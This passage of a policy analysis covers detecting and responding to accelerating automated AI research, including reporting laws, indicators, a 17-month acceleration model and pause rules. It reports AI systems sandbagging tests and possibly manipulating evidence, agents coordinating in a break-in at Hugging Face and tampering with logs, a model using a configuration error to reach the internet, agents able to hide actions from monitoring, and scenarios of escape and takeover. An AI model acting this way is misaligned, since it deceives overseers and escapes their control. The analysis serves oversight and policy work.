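| Regular information on internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | The same | A general description of the company's safety process, with detailed reports only for models on the market |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report at any stage of a model's life |
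| Who decides whether a changed model needs a new report | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Both state laws also require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must review those assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could classify months of automated research as an experiment rather than extensive use.

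In Europe, coverage depends partly on how courts read the AI Act. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to develop commercial models should not qualify for the exemption, though nobody has tested this in court.

Regulators would also have trouble checking what they receive. Both state laws require summaries rather than the underlying data, and neither provides an independent way to verify them. New York regulators will at least know which companies to ask, because large developers must register every two years. California has no register, but it protects employees who report dangers. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but they would have to know whom to ask, and the bill could block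 only external releases.

Even an honest summary might not help much with a cascade. The state laws require summaries to cover catastrophic risk, and a company could describe that risk accurately without saying how fast its methods were improving. Chan and colleagues therefore want standard figures on how much research is automated and how fast it is progressing. Quarterly summaries may also be too infrequent. If a new generation of models took four weeks, as in OpenAI's example of Critical speed, a company could develop three generations between summaries.

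### Indicators without a trigger

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 indicators that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Ten concern how far automation has gone or how fast AI is improving. The table shows the ones most useful for detecting a cascade.

| Indicator | What a change could mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's results on research tasks | AI may soon be able to do more of the research | Tests leave out unclear goals and long projects |
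| AI alone compared with people, and with people using AI | If AI alone does best, people may add little | Trials are expensive and depend on who takes part |
| Compute as a share of research spending | A rise suggests that AI is replacing labour | The share also rises when a company buys more chips for other reasons |
| How researchers spend their time | People may be moving from doing research to checking it | Tracking software intrudes on privacy |
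| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | A faster fall means that methods are improving faster | It shows an acceleration only after it has begun |

The first indicator would probably change earliest, and the last is the most direct evidence of faster progress. To interpret an acceleration, observers would also need a suitable baseline and figures for how many staff and chips a company had added.

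The other four concern only oversight. For example, one counts incidents in which AI tried to undermine real research, and another measures how many faults in AI's work get past human reviewers. A third measures how often a company's safeguards catch an AI system that has been instructed to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting. These don't measure the loop's strength, but a company with poor results would have less reason to trust its other figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading indicators together. For example, they would worry more about AI's role in important decisions if the number of faults was rising too.

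Some of the figures would be easy to produce, because a company already knows its headcount and compute spending. Governments could collect the more sensitive ones confidentially, or as totals for the whole industry, though a total could hide one company pulling ahead. Outside researchers can estimate headcount and compute from public sources, but not how often AI makes important decisions.

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish several measures of this kind, including productivity and how often people have to intervene in AI's work. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has proposed a value of these measures that would trigger limits. Chan, Padarath and colleagues don't give a clear point at which automation becomes excessive either. Without one, people can argue about what each new figure means without having to act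 on it.

A regulator could set a provisional trigger despite the uncertainty. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, a company might cross the threshold when it spends about half its research budget on running AI, or about a quarter if algorithmic efficiency is improving tenfold a year. The regulator could order an investigation when that share reaches a quarter. This would sometimes be a false alarm, but an investigation costs far less than a halt, and its results would help to set a better trigger.

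### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. This could solve much of the problem with summaries, because an evaluator could look at the original records and question the staff.

METR's staff were already working at Anthropic when the company made the promise. Their access let them investigate possible bottlenecks better than any outsider could, but Anthropic kept most of their most informative evidence out of the published assessment. METR could therefore alert the people who saw the full assessment, but it was much less able to give everyone else a common signal.

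Other industries give inspectors more power. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and Kwon and Casper note that these inspectors see monitoring data in real time. Chan and colleagues suggest this as a model for AI, along with the federal office that supervises national banks. They also propose that independent evaluators test AI systems before a company uses them internally, which would close the gap between first use and first release.

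The September promises were voluntary, like the White House accord's provision for external auditors. An evaluator who depends on the company for access may hesitate to embarrass it, and the company can end the arrangement when the findings become inconvenient. Legal powers would help, but so would a simple agreement, made in advance, that lets evaluators announce that an indicator has passed a certain value without revealing the research behind it.

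### Could AI systems spoil the reading?

Most early warnings depend on tests, and AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that models may then behave differently, so tests could understate how badly they would behave in real work. A model could also hide an ability by doing worse on a test than it can. Chan and colleagues also cite OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-6 Astra as evidence that recent systems have become harder to monitor.

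The danger would be greatest near the threshold, when AI does much of the research and some of the checking. Anthropic advises developers at that stage to consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. Anthropic already relies on AI for some of this checking, having used its own models to rate how much of its research AI leads.

Company-wide measures, such as the pace of efficiency gains, are much less exposed to the problem of a model holding back in tests. If the model still did well in real research, its improvements would reduce the compute needed to train the next model. If it also held back in its research, it would not be speeding up progress, so there would be no cascade to detect.

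AI agents could distort these figures, because they may run the experiments and write the code that calculates efficiency. Researchers measure efficiency by the compute needed to reach a certain score, so a model that deliberately scored badly could also make progress look slower. People could guard against this by repeating some of the measurements themselves on separate machines. A company's payroll, chip purchases and electricity bills would be harder still to distort, and would help evaluators work out how much of an acceleration came from ordinary growth.

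## How much time would there be between the first sign and too late?

An accurate warning helps only if people have time to act on it, and the time they need depends on the action. A company might switch off a dangerous system within minutes but could need months to test whether a new model is safe. A government often needs more than a year to bring a law into effect.

### What "too late" could mean

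"Too late" most literally means that nobody can stop the AI systems any more. Chan and colleagues warn that capable systems might escape from their developer's computers and keep running elsewhere, in networks that would be hard to contain. An escape wouldn't require fast progress and could happen in an afternoon, before anyone had measured an acceleration, so an alarm based on the pace of research can't guarantee any warning time. AI systems with unintended goals could also corrupt the development of their successors. People could then still switch the machines off, but they couldn't trust any model built after that.

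It would also be too late if safety research fell so far behind that it could not catch up. Suppose a team needs three months to find out whether a model's safeguards work. At today's pace, the company's newest model is by then three months ahead of the one the team tested. At ten times that pace, it is ahead by what would now take two and a half years, and the result may no longer apply. AI could speed up safety research as well, but people would then have to rely on AI to check AI. Safety research is already behind, before any explosion has begun. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that AISI told the British prime minister, in a letter published on 30 November 2026, that researchers have no reliable evidence that existing safeguards could control more powerful systems.

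Governments need the most time to act. New York's RAISE Act, for example, became law in December 2025 but takes effect only in January 2027. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes political institutions as very slow. Governments would probably start late, too. AISI's letter warns that officials may learn what companies' internal models can do only after a long delay.

Rivals run out of time when someone else's lead grows too large. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If AI progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. A state with that lead might be able to defeat the others before they caught up.

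### The 17-month example

Chan and colleagues work through an example of how fast AI might progress once it does all the research. They average estimates from three fields of AI, which gives a λ (the benefit of extra researchers) of 1.40 and a β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find) of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

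They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how quickly training efficiency doubles today. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and the ninth about two weeks. However many doublings there are, together they never take more than 4.5/(1 − 0.763) = 19 months. In the equation, the pace of progress is inversely proportional to the time left before month 19. If t is the number of months since full automation, then

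pace compared with today = 19/(19 − t)

| Pace compared with today | Months since full automation | Time needed for a year of today's progress | Months left before tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 12 months | 17.1 |
| 1.5× | 6.3 | 8 months | 10.8 |
| 2× | 9.5 | 6 months | 7.6 |
| 3× | 12.7 | 4 months | 4.4 |
| 5× | 15.2 | 2.4 months | 1.9 |
| 10× | 17.1 | 5 weeks | 0 |

In practice, something would limit the pace before month 19, so it would never become infinite. A tenfold pace is a convenient but arbitrary marker for the point at which people could no longer test models or pass laws in the usual way.

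An alarm that went off as soon as the pace doubled would leave about seven and a half months before the tenfold mark. But nobody could be sure then that the pace had doubled. In the first nine and a half months, software would have advanced about as much as it now does in a year. That would put it only a few months ahead of the old trend, and one unusually good model could explain the difference.

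Suppose evaluators took six months to confirm the reading, long enough to see three new models if one arrived every two months. By then, the pace would be 5.4 times today's, and only about seven weeks would remain before the tenfold mark. In those six months, the company would have made roughly as much progress as it would in a year and a half at today's pace.

An alarm based on overall AI progress would go off even later, because the table counts only software. Anthropic calculates that software progress must triple in speed for overall progress to double in speed, if compute keeps growing as usual. In the example, software reaches that pace after 12.7 months, leaving only 4.4 months. If confirming the alarm took six months, progress would pass the tenfold mark before the confirmation was complete.

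### How the window changes with the assumptions

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. The table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | From double to tenfold pace | Left after six months of confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 7.6 months | 1.6 months |
| Efficiency at first grows 3× a year | 12.8 months | 6.8 months |
| Efficiency at first grows 10× a year | 6.1 months | A few days |
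| λ is 0.8 and β is 0.58, which leaves r unchanged | 12.6 months | 6.6 months |
| λ is 1.40 and β is 1.75, which lowers r to 0.8 | The pace never doubles | – |

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a λ of 1.40 is probably too high. With a λ of 0.8 and the same r, the window grows to about a year. Evaluators could then confirm the acceleration and still have half a year to respond.

If r is 0.8, which is within the error ranges for two of the three fields, the first three doublings take about as long as nine do in the original example. An alarm set to go off at double the pace would correctly stay silent.

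Long training runs might also slow progress. Chan and colleagues note that a run can currently take three months or more. If a new model always took three months, a company could reach ten times today's pace only by making each model about 100 times as efficient as the last. If each model were four times as efficient as the last, the pace would never exceed three times today's. But a company might avoid the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by finding methods that reach the same capability with less training, though nobody knows how far either could go.

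Slow training would also make an acceleration harder to confirm, because there would be fewer models to measure. Three generations would take nine months, which is longer than progress takes to go from double to tenfold pace in the original example. An evaluator would have to judge whether progress was accelerating from one or two very large jumps.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate faster progress in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. By comparison, in the first year of the example from Chan and colleagues, software advances only as much as it would in about a year and a half at today's pace.

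One reason for the difference is that Davidson and Houlden include a jump in speed when a huge AI workforce takes over from a few thousand people, while Chan and colleagues start their example at today's pace. If full automation doubled the pace immediately, the first nine and a half months in the table would disappear. Davidson and Houlden also see a substantial chance that the explosion stops after a few years' worth of progress, in which case it could be over before anyone had confirmed it.

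### Warnings before full automation

The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, and some signs have appeared well before that. At the start of 2026, the average OpenAI researcher directed about half a working day of AI labour each day. According to AISI's letter, that has since risen to almost six working days. In a blog post titled *2027*, therandomarchivist reports that in November OpenAI rated a model called Astra 6.2 as High for self-improvement, the lower of its two danger levels. The post is weak evidence for this.

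METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, matters more. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the last year as they would previously have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". If METR is right, the overall pace of progress at one leading company has already doubled while people still do part of the research.

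In that case, people have the time until full automation plus whatever remains afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, so there could easily be a year or more left before the 17 months start. But that time can't simply be added to the table, because if software progress has already doubled in pace when full automation arrives, the company starts at month 9.5.

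METR's assessment also gives a rough idea of how long confirmation takes. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) describes the acceleration as a difference between 2026 and the previous year and a half. If the acceleration began in January, the public learned of it about ten months later, even though METR had staff inside the company from August.

### How quickly OpenAI noticed and stopped

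In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test began to coordinate, and many of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Chan and colleagues note that the agents had also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

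OpenAI later paused some of the training for models it planned to release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it announced this two-week pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce the restart to the public until three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

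The pauses show that a company can quickly stop a large part of its work when it wants to. Nine days is also far less than six months, but at ten times today's pace a company would make three months of progress in nine days.

But a cascade would be much harder to recognise than a break-in, because no victim would report it and the evidence would be a trend that people could explain in several ways. OpenAI also had a clear reason to restart in October, because it had fixed the security flaws its tests had found. There is no similar repair for a self-improvement loop that has become too strong. And since OpenAI paused for only days or weeks, its record is weak evidence of whether it would stop for months while its rivals carried on.

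Even after a pause, it can be hard to know whether a company has its systems under control. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes.

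Anthropic's decision to delay its next model more closely resembles a response to a cascade, because no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that initial training would start in January instead of November, to give the company time to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by then. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

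### The case against acting early

Since confirmation could use up most of the available time, some people want to act before it is complete. Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be gradual, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz reports this view sympathetically but worries that some people have overreacted to METR's findings and now expect superintelligence in 2027.

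Naam gives the best evidence for waiting in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messy. From June to October 2026, the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend predicted. These figures are hard to dismiss because they come from actual work at a leading company. However, Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic has not published figures in the same detail. Naam and METR could each be right about the company they studied.

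Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, also accepts that AI is improving AI research and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but he does not think this will lead to a fast takeoff.

METR's estimate also calls for caution. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and that METR has close ties to the industry. The report also came out about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, when evidence of fast progress might have attracted investors. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, but governments would be asking companies and the public to make large sacrifices based on evidence that almost nobody outside Anthropic and METR can inspect.

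An unnecessary pause would delay help for people who need it. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or even decades. Repeated false alarms would also make people less willing to respond to the next alarm. A rule that halted research after a few months of doubled progress might have stopped Anthropic in spring 2026, because of a reading that looked like a false alarm by September. METR's report makes it less certain that the alarm was false, so even months later it is unclear whether such a halt would have been a mistake.

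How much evidence would justify a pause depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If an unnecessary pause did one unit of harm and an unchecked cascade did 100, a pause that reliably prevented the cascade would be worthwhile even if the chance of a cascade were only 2%. If the pause only moved the research to a rival, it would prevent nothing and would not be worthwhile however likely the cascade was. People who agree about METR's data may therefore still disagree about acting early because they disagree about whether a pause would work.

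### Limits that do not depend on an alarm

A limit that always applies would avoid much of the problem of confirming the first sign. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares it to a control rod in a reactor. The wait works by lengthening the time between one generation of models and the next.

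The table shows the most generations that could fit into a year if each new model must finish its wait before it helps to train the next one.

| Waiting period | Training takes three months | Training takes four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 3.1 |

With today's training times, Anthropic's 14 days make little difference. A 90-day wait would halve the number of generations, or cut it by about three quarters if training became much faster. It would therefore have the most effect when an alarm was least likely to come in time. But a waiting period doesn't limit how much better each model is than the last. A company could also keep using an older model for research during the wait, so the loop would slow down without stopping.

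A limit on capability gains would deal with large jumps more directly. Ord mentions a maximum increase per month and compulsory pauses at certain capability levels, and Chan and colleagues suggest a limit on gains within a given period. For example, a law might allow a company's best model to gain 15 points a year on the ECI, about the recent rate. A company that trained a model 20 points better than its last would have to wait 16 months before using it, even internally. Regulators would not have to work out whether AI, new chips or extra staff had caused the gain, which is the hardest part of interpreting an alarm.

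Such a limit is weak because it depends on a score. A single model can easily exceed a monthly limit, so the limit would have to cover a longer period. Companies would also have a reason to favour tests on which their models did badly, and a general index could miss a dangerous gain in one narrow skill. Regulators could measure a model only after the company had trained it, and by then someone could steal it or it could try to escape.

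Under a stopping rule agreed beforehand, a company could instead pause first and have evaluators check the reading afterwards. The company might agree to stop using its newest models for AI research whenever the measured pace of that research doubled. Evaluators could then take six months to check without using up the seven and a half months in the example. If the reading was wrong, the company would have had less help from AI for half a year, but people could have continued the research with older models. The company would also have to agree in advance on who could order the pause and what evidence would end it, because agreeing to either would be much harder once it was falling behind.

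Chan and colleagues want data-centre operators and AI companies to develop ways to pause particular research workloads, so that a company could halt its automated research without cutting off its customers. They also want governments to prepare tools for checking whether other companies and countries are obeying a limit. Each could take longer to build than the window in the 17-month example.

Giving someone the power to order a pause is also risky. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could stop it. He also expects large companies to shape the rules in ways that keep smaller ones out. A published trigger and a fixed time limit would leave officials less discretion, but would also make it harder to respond to an unforeseen danger.

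A limit on one company may achieve little. If Anthropic trained a new model every three months and did nothing during each 14-day wait, it would lose about seven weeks a year. That is a large part of a lead that Amodei says is rarely more than a few months.
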